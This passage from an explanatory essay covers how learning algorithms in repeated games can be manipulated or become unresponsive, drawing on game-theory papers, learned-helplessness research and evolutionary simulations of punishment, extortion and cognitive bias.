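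The proof also assumes that the leader knows everything relevant about the learner's payoffs. In a *Bayesian game*, the learner has private information, such as how much it values an item for sale. Mansour and colleagues give an example where the leader beats its benchmark even though the learner runs a separate low-swap-regret rule for each possible value. They prove that a stronger condition, *polytope swap regret*, is enough to prevent this. It applies to whole plans, each of which specifies an action for every possible value. With three actions and ten values there are 59,049 plans, and the running time of their method grows with that number.

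Hartline notes that games with several moves in sequence also need a stronger condition. Some learners treat a block of rounds as one such game and choose how to respond at each point in it. Low swap regret over single moves does not guarantee that these learners are safe from exploitation.

A leader facing several learners can manipulate them as a group even when each has low swap regret. Collina and colleagues give the example of sellers whose algorithms set prices on a marketplace, while the marketplace's owner tries to profit from how they learn. They construct rules that prevent this manipulation, but the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round. They also prove that no efficient method can give this protection in all games, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

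Even when the protection works fully, it only limits the leader to its Stackelberg value, and the Stackelberg outcome can heavily favor the leader. A learner with zero swap regret still accepts 1 of the 10 units in the division game and pays the cyberattacker.

### Which learning rule to choose

A learner may also do better by letting the other player earn more than its Stackelberg value. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, holding the other player to that value rules out mutual cooperation.

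Manipulation can help or hurt in the contracts that Guruganesh and colleagues study. A worker chooses no effort, some effort at a cost of 1/6, or full effort at a cost of 1/2, and the project succeeds with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively. Success is worth 1 to the employer, who pays the worker a share of it. If that share is fixed, the employer can earn at most 1/3 per round.

Against a mean-based worker, the employer can do better than with the best fixed contract by paying a share slightly above 2/3 for the first half and nothing afterwards. The worker makes full effort in the first half and earns about 1/6 per round. After the pay stops, the total that some effort would have earned over all rounds so far is still positive, so the worker makes some effort without pay and loses 1/6 per round until the end. The employer averages 5/12 per round and the worker ends up with about 0. Two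 fixed contracts tie for best, and the worker would also have earned 0 under the one that pays a 1/3 share, but 1/6 per round under the one that pays 2/3.

In other contract problems, both sides do better than they would under the best fixed contract, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor. An employer that expects unpaid work later can gain by paying more at the start than it otherwise would. If the pay stops late enough, the worker keeps part of the extra pay. The employer would not make this offer to a worker with low swap regret, because it would gain nothing by changing the contract over time.

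This makes it hard to call any one learning rule the best. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) therefore uses a weaker standard. A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule does at least as well in the long run against every kind of opponent and clearly better against some. The opponent knows the rule and plays whatever sequence of moves maximizes its own payoffs.

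Every rule with low swap regret passes this test. Exponential weights fails it in some games, where another rule does at least as well in the long run against every opponent. But infinitely many rules pass, and in many cases the rule that improves on exponential weights does not have low swap regret.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a learning rule by its *menu*, the set of all long-run patterns of play that an opponent can bring about against it. All rules with low swap regret have the same menu. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) notes that an opponent can also bring about everything on that menu against any other low-regret rule. It is therefore the smallest menu a low-regret rule can have, and a designer can add outcomes to it that might benefit the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only a rule with high regret could produce mutual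 cooperation.

A learner that knows something about the other player's payoffs can choose its learning rule more precisely. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) considers a learner that knows its own payoffs and how likely each type of opponent is, and commits to a rule in advance. The best low-regret rule can then be computed efficiently. Under this rule, the learner in effect offers each type of opponent a pattern of play and switches to a low-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from it. Without the low-regret requirement, the known method is efficient only when the game or the number of types is small.

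The choice also depends on whether the other player is learning. In most games, a player can get close to its own Stackelberg value by steering a low-regret opponent. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers when a player should give up low regret to do this. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. The algorithms reach competitive prices at any speed, so the firms choose speeds based on the profits they make before prices get there.

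Some of these choices are unavailable to a plain learner. The best rule against unknown opponents relies on a commitment and on information about what the opponents want, both of which are added mechanisms.

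## How learners become unresponsive when rewards are weak

A learner can keep accepting bad treatment long after resisting has become the better choice. Suppose the cyberattacker shuts down its servers, but a forgotten script still emails the demand for 100 dollars every day. Refusing now costs nothing and saves 100 dollars, but a plain learner that has settled on paying may keep paying for years.

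This is *unresponsiveness*, a state in which a learner no longer tries an action that would now pay better, or barely adjusts towards it. It can come about in four ways:

- The better action pays only slightly more, so each experience changes the learner very little.
- The learner tries the better action so rarely that it never corrects a low estimate of that action.
- The learner gets used to bad treatment and stops reacting to it.
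- The learner comes to believe that nothing it does matters, and carries this belief into new situations.

### Small differences in reward

Let p be the probability that a policy gradient learner refuses, and let Δ be the extra reward from refusing. The number θ now sets the probability of refusing, and the average update from the opening example raises it by

α p(1 − p) Δ

A small rise in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows by about α p²(1 − p)² Δ per demand. The number of demands it takes to get from a starting probability p₀ to 50% is therefore

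(1/αΔ) × ∫ dp / [p²(1 − p)²], taken from p₀ to 0.5

For p₀ = 0.01 the integral is about 108, so the learner needs 108/(αΔ) demands. With α = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Starting chance of refusing | Refusing saves 100 dollars | Refusing saves 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 | 1,330 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 10,100 | 101,000 |

A learner takes ten times as long to learn from a reward that is ten times weaker, and nearly ten times as long if its initial chance of refusing is ten times lower. If it faces one demand a day and starts with a 1% chance of refusing, it needs about three years to reach a 50% chance of refusing a demand for 100 dollars, and about 30 years for a demand for 10 dollars. It spends almost half of that time getting from 1% to 2%.

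The total loss is about 103,000 dollars in both cases because the smaller demand goes on for ten times as long. Weak rewards for resisting let someone who takes a little at a time continue for decades, but they don't increase the learner's total loss. The same arithmetic applies to a victim of theft who gains only slightly by punishing the thief.

Noise makes weak rewards even harder to learn from. The average push towards refusing grows in proportion to the number of demands, while the random scatter grows with the square root of that number. A reward ten times weaker therefore takes about a hundred times as many demands to stand out from the noise. A higher learning rate moves the learner towards refusing faster, but it enlarges the push and the scatter equally.

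### Actions the learner has stopped trying

When the attacks stop, a Q-learner that counts only the current day's reward has an estimate of −100 for paying and −150 for refusing. With α = 0.1, one refusal raises its estimate for refusing to −135. After four refusals the estimate is about −98, which is above −100, so the learner switches to refusing. If it explores with ε = 0.1, the four refusals take around 40 days.

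If exploration fades over time, the learner may never get that far. Under the schedule that limited losses against always-defect, the learner picks a random action with probability e^(−βt), where β = 0.001. If the attacks stop after day 7,000, the learner will refuse an average of 0.46 more times. It has a 63% chance of never refusing again and about a 1 in 800 chance of refusing the four times it needs. A bigger reward for refusing would hardly help, because the learner has to refuse before it can discover the reward.

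### Getting used to bad treatment

In the Bush-Mosteller rule, which comes from the psychology of the 1950s, a learner compares each payoff with an *aspiration level* A, the payoff it regards as good enough. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicate a version that Macy and Flache published in 2002. Each round produces a *stimulus* between −1 and 1:

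s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible gap between a payoff and A)

If p is now the probability of the action that the learner just took, the update is

p ← p + α s (1 − p) if s is positive

p ← p + α s p if s is negative

The learner repeats actions that satisfied it and switches away from those that didn't, even if the alternative is worse. Because it seeks a good enough payoff rather than the highest one, it is a plain learner only in a loose sense.

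The aspiration level can also adapt. Flache and Macy (2006), in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, let it move towards the average of recent payoffs, and call this *habituation*. They set the prisoner's dilemma payoffs at 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the temptation to defect is slightly weaker than before.

Suppose that after a long spell of mutual cooperation, a learner almost always cooperates and has an aspiration level of 3. Its partner then starts defecting in every round, and the learner's payoff drops to 0. If the aspiration level moves a fifth of the way towards the latest payoff each round, the stimulus is −1 in the first round, −0.11 in the tenth and −0.01 in the twentieth. With α = 0.01, the learner's chance of cooperating has dropped only to about 95% by the time its aspiration level is close to 0.

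The learner can still recover, because an occasional defection earns 1, which now exceeds its aspiration level. But it needs roughly 700 more rounds to bring its chance of cooperating down to 50%, compared with about 140 for a learner whose aspiration level stayed at 3.

High aspirations also have a drawback. When the aspiration level is fixed at 3, even the payoff of 1 from mutual defection falls short, so the learner keeps returning to cooperation. It ends up cooperating about 45% of the time and earning around 0.55 per round, below its security level of 1. The learner that lowered its aspirations reacts far more slowly but eventually learns to defect every time.

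Flache and Macy simulated two such learners playing each other, with a high learning rate. When the aspiration level stayed at 2, the players moved between outcomes for a while, then settled into mutual cooperation after a chance run of it. When the aspiration level adapted, cooperation kept breaking down. Players who had got used to a payoff of 3 no longer found it rewarding, and a single payoff of 0 disappointed them greatly. They sometimes fell into long spells of mutual defection because habituation made them temporarily unresponsive to their low payoffs.

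These spells ended because players who expect a payoff of 1 find a payoff of 3 very rewarding. That recovery needs a high learning rate. Flache and Macy also accept that their fixed-aspiration model poorly fits the steady decline of cooperation in experiments with people. Izquierdo and colleagues, who kept aspirations fixed, also found that learning speed matters. With an aspiration level of 2, slow learners can stay for a long time near a point where each cooperates 37% of the time, and small random mistakes can greatly change the outcome.

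A policy gradient learner avoids this problem, even though its baseline b also falls under bad treatment. Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the average update, which depends only on the difference Δ between the two actions.

### Learned helplessness

The three problems so far concern particular actions, but a learner may also form a general belief that its actions make no difference. Psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier studied this in dogs in the 1960s. Some dogs could end an electric shock by pressing a panel. Others received the same shocks, but nothing they did had any effect. When the experimenters later put the dogs in a box where they could escape by jumping over a low barrier, many from the second group lay there instead. A learner shows *learned helplessness* when it has experienced outcomes it could not control and then fails to use the control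 it does have.

The helpless dogs had stopped trying to escape, so they never learned that escape would work. The encyclopedia article *Learned helplessness* reports that threats, rewards and demonstrations had no effect on them. The experimenters had to move the dogs' legs through the motions of escaping at least twice before the dogs would jump by themselves.

Helplessness learned in one task can also carry over to a quite different one. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed students to loud noise they could not stop or to problems that had no solution. Either experience made students worse at both escaping noise and solving anagrams later. This kind of transfer might occur in a neural network, because the same weights produce its estimates for every situation, but it could not occur in a tabular Q-learner, where bad results in one state change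 only the entries for that state and those leading to it.

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that passivity is the unlearned reaction to long-lasting harm, and that animals learn that they have control. This reversed their original view that the animals learned that their actions and outcomes were unrelated. In rats, uncontrollable shocks strongly activate a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus, which produces passivity. When the animal has control, the medial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the reaction.

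Under the revised theory, an animal needs some experience of success to become active, so ending the harm isn't enough. This fits the evidence from the dogs that recovered only after someone had moved them through the escape.

In 2009 the computational neuroscientists Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan put beliefs about control into Bayesian terms. An agent enters each new environment with a prior belief about how far its actions affect outcomes, based on the environments it has known before. A simplified example shows how this can stop it from trying. Suppose each attempt costs 1. If the environment is controllable, an attempt has a one in five chance of finding a response that is worth 20 in total. If the environment is uncontrollable, every attempt fails. With a belief c that the environment is controllable, an attempt is worthwhile when

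c × 1/5 × 20 > 1

so c must be above 1/4. An agent that starts at c = 1/2 gives up after five failures. If the environment is controllable, it has a 67% chance of succeeding before then. An agent whose history has left it with c = 1/10 never makes an attempt, so it learns nothing about the new environment. Given what it believes, each of its decisions is correct.

### Lack of control, low rewards or rare rewards?

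In the classic experiments, taking away control also made effort less rewarding on average and made success rarer. Any of these three changes could have discouraged people. Teodorescu and Erev tried to separate their effects with a simple game in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (2014).

Their 120 participants saw a grid of 120 keys and pressed one key in each of 100 trials. Pressing a key again always paid 0. Pressing a new key cost 1 point and earned 11 points with a probability of 10%, 20% or 100%, depending on the group, so the net payoff was either 10 or −1. Pressing new keys was the best strategy in all three groups, but participants had to discover this from their payoffs alone.

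Half of the participants played the game in this form. The researchers paired each of the others with one of these players and gave them no control over the reward for the first 50 trials. They got the reward of 11 whenever their partner did, whichever key they pressed, but still lost a point when they pressed a new key. They regained control in trial 51 without being told.

| Chance of reward | Average gain from a new key | Exploration with control throughout | Exploration after 50 trials without control |
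|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | Fell from about 70% of trials to 40% | Fell from about 70% to 40% |
| 20% | 1.2 | Stayed at about 70% | Fell to about 40% and mostly stayed low |
| 100% | 10 | No lasting difference between the groups | Dipped, then recovered as soon as control returned |

Classic helplessness appeared only in the middle row. People gave up when rewards were rare, even though they had control the whole time. A period without control did no lasting harm when rewards were certain.

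Beliefs about control did not follow the same pattern. Participants' ratings of how much their actions mattered hardly differed between the groups. Teodorescu and Erev also asked participants to predict the results of another player's choices, and measured how much those predictions varied with the action. Losing control reduced this variation only when rewards were certain, the condition in which people recovered immediately.

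Teodorescu and Erev explain their results by people's tendency to rely on small samples of past experience. Suppose a person remembers three earlier attempts. With a 10% chance of reward, all three will be failures 73% of the time, and exploring will look like a waste of points. With a 20% chance this happens 51% of the time, and when rewards are certain it never happens. People without control in the 20% group were rewarded even less often, in roughly 14% of trials, because their partners explored in only about 70% of them. For these people, three remembered attempts would all be failures 64% of the time.

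The experiment is less decisive about average rewards. With a 10% chance of reward, a new key gains only 0.1 points on average, which luck can easily hide. After 25 new keys, 54% of players in this group would have lost points overall, compared with only about 10% in the 20% group. Many people in the 10% group may therefore have stopped because exploring had lost them points, which would not require a bias towards small samples.

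A newer experiment seems to contradict the finding. Hew and Bramley, in *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026), had 93 people control a moving slider on a screen by adjusting two others that might influence it. Participants lost 1 point for each adjustment and earned 5 for each time step the slider was inside a target region. During three training rounds, half of the participants had little control because the links between the sliders were weak and erratic and there was a lot of random movement. All participants then had good control in three test rounds.

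People who had trained with little control made about 4.6 fewer adjustments in the test. A larger target region makes rewards more common, but the region's size made no significant difference. Hew and Bramley conclude that helplessness came from low control and did not depend on how common rewards were.

Hew and Bramley's counts from the training rounds may help reconcile the two studies. A reward followed about 22% of adjustments when control was good and 8% when it was poor, compared with 18% for large targets and 12% for small ones. Taking away control therefore reduced how often acting seemed to bring a reward much more than shrinking the target did. Rare rewards could explain at least part of the effect. Hew and Bramley describe their change in target size as an imprecise way to vary rewards. Each person's target also stayed the same size throughout, so nobody moved from rare rewards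 to frequent ones.

### Helplessness in artificial agents

*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) simulates agents that encounter threats, opportunities and possible allies. Each agent has a separate small neural network for each action, which predicts that action's reward. One type of agent is rewarded for dominance as well as physical survival, and the other for being useful to others. Hu trained 200 agents of each type for 1,500 steps at each of three levels of threat.

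Helplessness never appeared at low or moderate threat levels. Under severe threats, it averaged 15.2% among the dominance-seeking agents and stayed at zero among the others. A further 1,000 runs with dominance-seeking agents fell into two distinct groups, with helplessness averaging 20% in 704 runs and 0.4% in the other 296. These agents all faced the same threat level, so Hu attributes the split to the chance order of early events.

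Hu describes helplessness as emerging "without being hardwired", but the simulation includes it as one of the agent's options. An agent takes this option when its networks predict a result below a set limit for every other action. The simulation can therefore show when learners reach that limit and how much luck matters, but not where helplessness comes from.

*The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) examines a similar failure and proposes a remedy. An agent moves around a 20 by 20 grid and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. The grid has a 5 by 5 trap in the middle, where every move brings a small punishment (0.1 in the text, but 2 in a diagram of the grid). An ordinary deep Q-learner, which uses a neural network instead of a table, almost never reached the goal and stayed in the trap for most of each episode.

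A second learner, which earned extra reward for curiosity (reaching situations it could not yet predict), also failed. Shahid's explanation is that the trap is entirely predictable, so the learner stops earning the curiosity reward once it has learned how the trap works.

Shahid's remedy is modelled on the brain circuit in rats. One network uses the last 50 steps to estimate future punishment as a helplessness score between 0 and 1. A second number represents the agent's sense of control and lowers that score. If the result exceeds 0.8 while the agent is in the trap, the system overrides the learner and makes a random move. The sense of control then jumps towards 1 and fades by 0.5% per step. In ten runs, agents with this addition learned to leave the trap and reach the goal. They also did well in two new kinds of trap, where the other learners never succeeded.

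The remedy's strong effect is hard to explain. Once an override pushes the sense of control close to 1, the helplessness score cannot exceed 0.8 again for more than 300 steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the system should make only one or two forced moves in each. The ordinary learner already picks a random action in a tenth of its steps, or about 50 times in a full episode. The restored sense of control affects only the timing of the next override. A test with the same number of random moves at arbitrary times would show whether the helplessness score matters, but Shahid reports no such test.

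The remedy is an added mechanism because it overrides what the agent has learned. It also depends on a designer who has identified the trap in advance. An agent that pays an extortionist could similarly be forced to refuse. This would help if the attacks had stopped, but otherwise each forced refusal would cost the agent another 50 dollars.

### When giving up is a mistake

People without control in Teodorescu and Erev's game were right to stop exploring during the first 50 trials, when pressing a new key lost them a point and changed nothing. From trial 51, when control returned, the same behaviour was a mistake. People who kept pressing old keys could not notice the change, because those keys now gave 0 points and had usually given 0 before. In the 20% group, exploring 40% of the time instead of 70% reduced earnings by only about 0.36 points per trial.

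How often a learner should test its situation depends on how likely it is that something has changed. Let q be the probability that the cyberattacker has gone. Refusing once costs an extra 50 dollars if the attacker is still there. If the attacker has gone, and one refusal is enough to reveal this, the learner saves 100 dollars on every future day, which is worth 1,000 with γ = 0.9. Refusing is then better than paying forever if

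1,000q > 50(1 − q)

or when q is above about 5%. An agent that considers only the current day should refuse only if q is above a third. So a patient agent should test even when it thinks the attacker is probably still there.

A plain learner with a fixed exploration rate does not estimate q. With ε = 0.1, it spends an average of 5 dollars a day on refusals for as long as the attacks continue, and this money is wasted if the attacks never stop. If its exploration fades over time, the learner saves the money but loses its chance of noticing a change. Hu's helpless agents may not be making a mistake either, because they faced threats of 80 to 100 on a scale where their own strength could not exceed 100.

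### Rigid learners that refuse

Whether unresponsiveness harms a learner also depends on which habit it has formed. The formula for policy gradient learning is symmetrical, so a learner that refuses 99% of the time is as hard to change as one that pays 99% of the time. This is why the stubborn learner in the earlier example was so difficult to extort with attacks alone.

The learner benefits only if the expense makes the extortionist give up or stay away. Otherwise, by the time the learner is as likely to pay as not, it has lost about 10,000 dollars more than if it had paid from the start. Its slow learning makes it an unattractive target, but would also let a forgotten script drain its account for years.

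A Q-learner that has settled on paying doesn't find out that refusing is better than it estimates, because it no longer refuses. But if it has settled on refusing, an attack immediately lowers its estimate of refusing, and it soon starts to pay, even if it has stopped exploring. Fading exploration does protect it from an extortionist who begins with rewards, because a learner that never pays cannot discover that paying brings money back.

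## Protection by changing what the agent finds rewarding

A habit of refusing protects a learner only until it unlearns the habit through experience. Protection lasts longer if the agent learns from a *subjective reward*, which can differ from its material payoff. This added mechanism rewards the agent for resisting even when resisting lowers its material payoff.

### Theft and punishment

MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, and Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, study a game between a thief and a victim. The thief can steal, and the victim can retaliate. Suppose a theft moves 2 units from the victim to the thief, and punishing costs the victim 1 and the thief 4:

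| What happens | Thief's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft without punishment | 2 | −2 |
| Theft with punishment | −2 | −3 |

If the victim punishes every theft, stealing loses money and a learning thief stops. But the victim pays for each punishment immediately and benefits only once the thief has learned. The victim may learn that punishing is costly before the thief learns that stealing brings punishment.

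Two Q-learners, a thief and a victim, count only the current round's reward and start with every estimate at 0, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. If the thief steals and the victim punishes, the thief's estimate for stealing falls to −0.2 and the victim's estimate for punishing falls to −0.1, so both now prefer to do nothing. About ten rounds later, the thief explores by stealing again. This time the victim most likely does nothing, and the thief's estimate for stealing rises to 0.02. Soon the thief steals in 90% of rounds, and the victim punishes only 10% of the thefts.

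Exploration helped the thief because its low estimate for stealing was out of date. The victim's low estimate for punishing is accurate, so punishing again only confirms it. In the long run the victim loses 1.89 units per round.

Adding a bonus of 1.5 to the victim's reward for punishing a theft makes punishing worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the victim learns to punish, and further experience doesn't change this. Stealing then earns the thief 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6 on average, so it learns to stop. The victim's material loss drops to 0.29 per round, all of it from thefts the thief commits while exploring.

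If the bonus for punishing is below 1, punishing still has a negative reward and the victim unlearns it. If the bonus is above 3, being robbed and then punishing the thief brings a positive reward overall, so a learner with some influence over the thief might learn to invite thefts.

Raising the victim's starting estimate instead of its reward gives only temporary protection. If the estimate for punishing starts at 5, it drops below 0 after 18 punishments. The thief's exploration alone triggers 18 punishments in about 200 rounds, and then the thefts resume.

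MacGlashan and colleagues simulated Q-learning agents whose subjective rewards evolved. The agents learned from these rewards but reproduced in proportion to their material payoffs. They typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves, which was too strong to unlearn. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough that they quickly learned to rob victims who didn't punish. With the payoffs above, for example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for stealing would still leave it at 1.5 against such a victim. In an experiment with people, participants were similarly flexible about stealing and resolute about punishing.

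The long-run payoffs help to explain this difference. The table below ignores exploration and lists the thief's payoff first.

| | Victim learns from its material payoff | Victim always punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Thief learns from its material payoff | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Thief always steals | 2, −2 | −2, −3 |

A thief that always steals never earns more than one that learns, and it earns less against a victim that always punishes. Always punishing leaves the victim better off by 2 per round against a thief that learns, but worse off by 1 against a thief that always steals. Victims therefore benefit from always punishing if most thieves learn, but if every thief always stole, they would do better to tolerate the theft.

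Morris and colleagues describe the same tension for both roles. Flexibility lets a player treat different opponents differently, but in a competitive game it can lead to systematically poor choices. They conclude that the game's learning dynamics determine how evolution resolves this tension.

### How people respond to extortion

People also resist exploitation even when doing so lowers their own payoff. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with computer programs that used either extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. Participants earned the most against either type by cooperating fully. A generous strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation and punishes defection only mildly, so it never earns more than its opponent. Participants played 60 rounds without knowing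 that they faced a program, according to the Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the results for the most extortionate and most generous programs. Participants cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but was 33.3% against the extortionate one.

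The extortioner still earned more than each of its human opponents. In a later review, *Extortion*, Milinski (2021) says that participants gave in during the first half of the game and then held back before reaching 75% cooperation. He interprets this as costly punishment. Against the extortionate strategy with a factor of 3, for example, a player who cooperates half the time rather than all the time lowers their own payoff by 0.39 per round and the extortioner's by 1.17.

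A concern for fairness between people seems a more likely explanation than slow learning from weak rewards. Slow learning is possible, since cooperation raised participants' own payoffs only slightly against the extortioner. But McAvoy and colleagues note that the difference between the two programs disappears when people know in advance that they are playing a computer, and knowing this doesn't change the payoffs from cooperating.

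A designer could give a learner a similar motive with the penalty from the division game, now set at w times the amount by which the other player is ahead. Suppose cooperation gains the learner g compared with mutual defection. An extortioner with factor χ then gains χg, so the learner's subjective gain is

g − w(χ − 1)g = g[1 − w(χ − 1)]

This is positive only if χ is below 1 + 1/w. With w = 1, the learner accepts a factor of 1.5 but learns to defect against a factor of 3. An extortioner that knows w can set its factor just below 2, which leaves the learner about a third of the joint gain instead of the quarter it would get at a factor of 3. With w = 4, the limit is 1.25 and the learner gets about 44%. But if the extortioner keeps its factor at 3, either learner gets 1 per round when it could have had 1.91.

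The same penalty can make a learner refuse to pay the cyberattacker. If the learner pays, it loses 100 dollars and the attacker gains 100, which puts the attacker 200 dollars ahead. If it refuses, it loses 150 dollars and the attacker loses 500, so the attacker is not ahead and no penalty applies. With a weight of w on the attacker's lead, the learner therefore refuses when 100 + 200w is more than 150, or when w is above 1/4. However, the learner has to know that somebody is collecting the money, because otherwise it has no gap to penalize.

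### When extortion pays despite resistance

Withholding cooperation works on an extortioner that cares about the lost income and has no better option. Two experiments with people in both roles changed these conditions.

In the first, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), generous strategies prevailed when both players had the same incentives. In another treatment, one player in each pair could earn a bonus by finishing ahead. These players often turned to extortion, and their partners' defections didn't stop them. According to Milinski, the extortioners in all but one group became even less cooperative as the game went on. The bonus made up for the income they lost when their partners resisted.

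Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) studied unequal power in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. One player played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others at the same time, like an employer with two employees. In one treatment, the central player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a third person who had been waiting and earning nothing.

In Milinski's review, a central player is an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners while still making cooperation profitable for those partners. Almost half of the central players who could replace their partners met both criteria, compared with only one player among those who could not. These extortioners earned more than both their partners and the other central players. Partners who cooperated half the time or less were more likely to be replaced.

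Changing a learner's reward doesn't give it any more bargaining power. If the learner can be replaced, punishing an extortioner hurts only the learner. A learner that strongly dislikes being behind would refuse to be extorted, lose its place and earn nothing for at least ten rounds, while the extortioner continued with another partner.

### Overvaluing the better role

A learner can also exploit another by pushing it into a less rewarding role. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) simulates this in small groups that stay together for many rounds.

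One of their games is the *hawk-dove game*, in which two members of the group compete for a resource worth 2. A hawk takes the resource from a dove. Two doves leave it to chance, so each gets 1 on average. Two hawks fight, and the loser pays 4 for its injuries, so each gets an average of −1. In a group of ten with randomly chosen opponents, the average payoffs are:

| Hawks in the group | Each hawk earns | Each dove earns | Group average |
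|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With five hawks, nobody can gain by switching. If a dove became a sixth hawk, its payoff would fall from 0.44 to 0.33. The simulated learners settled close to this arrangement, with about half playing hawk most of the time. Each had learned its best action given what the others were doing, but the hawks still earned 50% more than the doves.

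Now suppose one of the doves has a subjective reward that values the resource at 2.4 instead of its true worth of 2. It prefers to play hawk against five other hawks. Switching to hawk initially lowers its material payoff from 0.44 to 0.33. But the other hawks also earn 0.33, and any one of them could get 0.44 by becoming a dove. Once one of them does, the group has five hawks again and the biased learner earns 0.67.

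McNamara and colleagues let the size of this bias evolve in a population of 15,000. Selection favoured overvaluing the better role in small groups, but the bias almost disappeared in groups of 50, where one individual has little effect on what the others learn. They point out that this protection requires only a higher reward for the better role, so the agents need no theory of mind and don't even have to recognise each other.

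Overvaluing the resource works less well once every learner does it. If all ten learners overvalue it by a fifth, six of them play hawk. Hawks and doves then earn the same, so nobody is stuck in a worse role, but the average payoff drops from 0.56 to 0.33. In the simulations, too, the advantage of playing hawk vanished and average payoffs fell. Most individuals would have earned slightly more per round as doves, but playing dove more often would have taught the others to play hawk.

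Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, find a similar bias in shared projects, where each member of a group decides how much to invest and all benefit from the total. If one member invests less, the others learn to make up part of the shortfall. A learner that follows immediate rewards never connects its own lower investment with this later help. Over many generations, however, selection favoured individuals that overestimate the cost of investing, because they invest less and benefit from the others' help. The bias lowered investment overall, and it was strongest in pairs and faded in larger groups.

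### A rigid player among four learners

*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example to isolate the advantage of being inflexible. Five players each choose action A or B, and each earns 1 for every other player who chose the opposite action. If everyone picks at random with equal probability, each player earns 2 on average, because two of the four others are expected to choose the opposite action.

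Now let one player always choose B while the other four learn. Suppose each learner ends up choosing B with probability p. A learner that chooses A earns 1 from the rigid player and an average of 3p from the other three learners. If it chooses B, it earns 3(1 − p). Learning stops shifting its choices when the two are equal:

1 + 3p = 3(1 − p)

This gives p = 1/3. Each learner then earns 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, the same as before. The rigid player earns 1 for each learner that chooses A, so it averages 4 × 2/3 = 8/3.

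McNamara and colleagues describe this as exploiting the others' learning, but most of the four measures do not support that. A player who chooses each action with equal probability earns 2 on average whatever the other four do, so the security level is 2, and the learners reach it. They have no regret because both actions pay the same. The rigid player earns what its commitment brings when the learners respond this way, and gains nothing more by manipulating them.

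The group's total rises from 10 to 10⅔, and the rigid player takes the whole increase. Nobody earns less than before, so this isn't exploitation if an exploiter must benefit at someone else's expense. The unequal split still matters in evolution, where a player that earns 8/3 leaves more offspring than one that earns 2.

The advantage depends on how many others are rigid. The same calculation gives the following payoffs when several players always choose B:

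| Players who always choose B | Each of them earns | Each learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | No learners left |

Two rigid players do even better than one, but when there are three or more, the learners do better than the rigid players. In simulations by McNamara and colleagues, an extreme bias likewise helps if the rest of the group is flexible or has the opposite bias, but is risky if others share it. In a game where individuals either search for food or take a share of what others find, some simulated populations split into three types. One overvalued food it had found itself, another overvalued food it took from others, and a third had little bias and adapted to its group.

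### Rewards that include the other player's payoff

The biases described so far benefit the learner that has them. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2017) ask when individuals would evolve to find helping rewarding. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Each individual inherits four subjective rewards, one for each possible outcome of a round, and learns from these instead of its material payoffs.

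The learning rule adds each reward to a running total for the action that produced it, so positive rewards strengthen an action and negative rewards weaken it. Two players can therefore settle permanently on an outcome only if both find it positively rewarding. A learner that receives a negative reward for cooperating while the other player defects (the "sucker" outcome) can't get stuck in that position.

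Dridi and Akçay first compared four types of reward. A purely other-regarding learner, which finds cooperation rewarding whatever the other player does, lost to each of the other three types in head-to-head competition and survived only in mixed populations. A "realistic" learner, whose rewards had the same signs as its material payoffs, was evolutionarily stable when b was low enough relative to c.

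When all four rewards could evolve freely, the most successful type at low values of b/c had a negative reward only for being the sucker. As b/c rose, types that valued mutual cooperation became more common, and they too usually had a negative reward for being the sucker. But selfish learners, which found only defection rewarding, made up roughly 15 to 20% of the simulated history at every value of b/c, and were the most common type when b/c was high. When each pair met for only 10 rounds instead of 150, selfish learners were the most common type at every value of b/c, because the conditional cooperators didn't have time to learn to defect against them.

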